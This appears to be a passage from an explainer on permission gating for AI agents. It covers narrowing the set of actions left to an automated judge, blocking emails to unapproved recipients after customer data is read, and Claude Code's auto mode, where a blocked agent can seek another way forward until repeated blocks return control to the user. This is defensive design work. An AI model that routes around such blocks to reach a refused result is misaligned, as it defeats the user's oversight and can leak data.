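A designer can reduce that risk by narrowing D. For example, the gate could allow email to an unapproved recipient only if the user named that person in the request. It could also block all email to unapproved recipients once the agent has read customer records, which takes one extra bit of memory. Both rules would stop some harmless emails, but neither depends on a judge.

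In auto mode, D is much wider because it includes most shell commands. The judge also replaces the user's approval, so a wrong answer can allow an action that the user would have refused. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Narrowing the policy does not reduce false blocks, which can stop the agent from finishing its task. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent can look for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.
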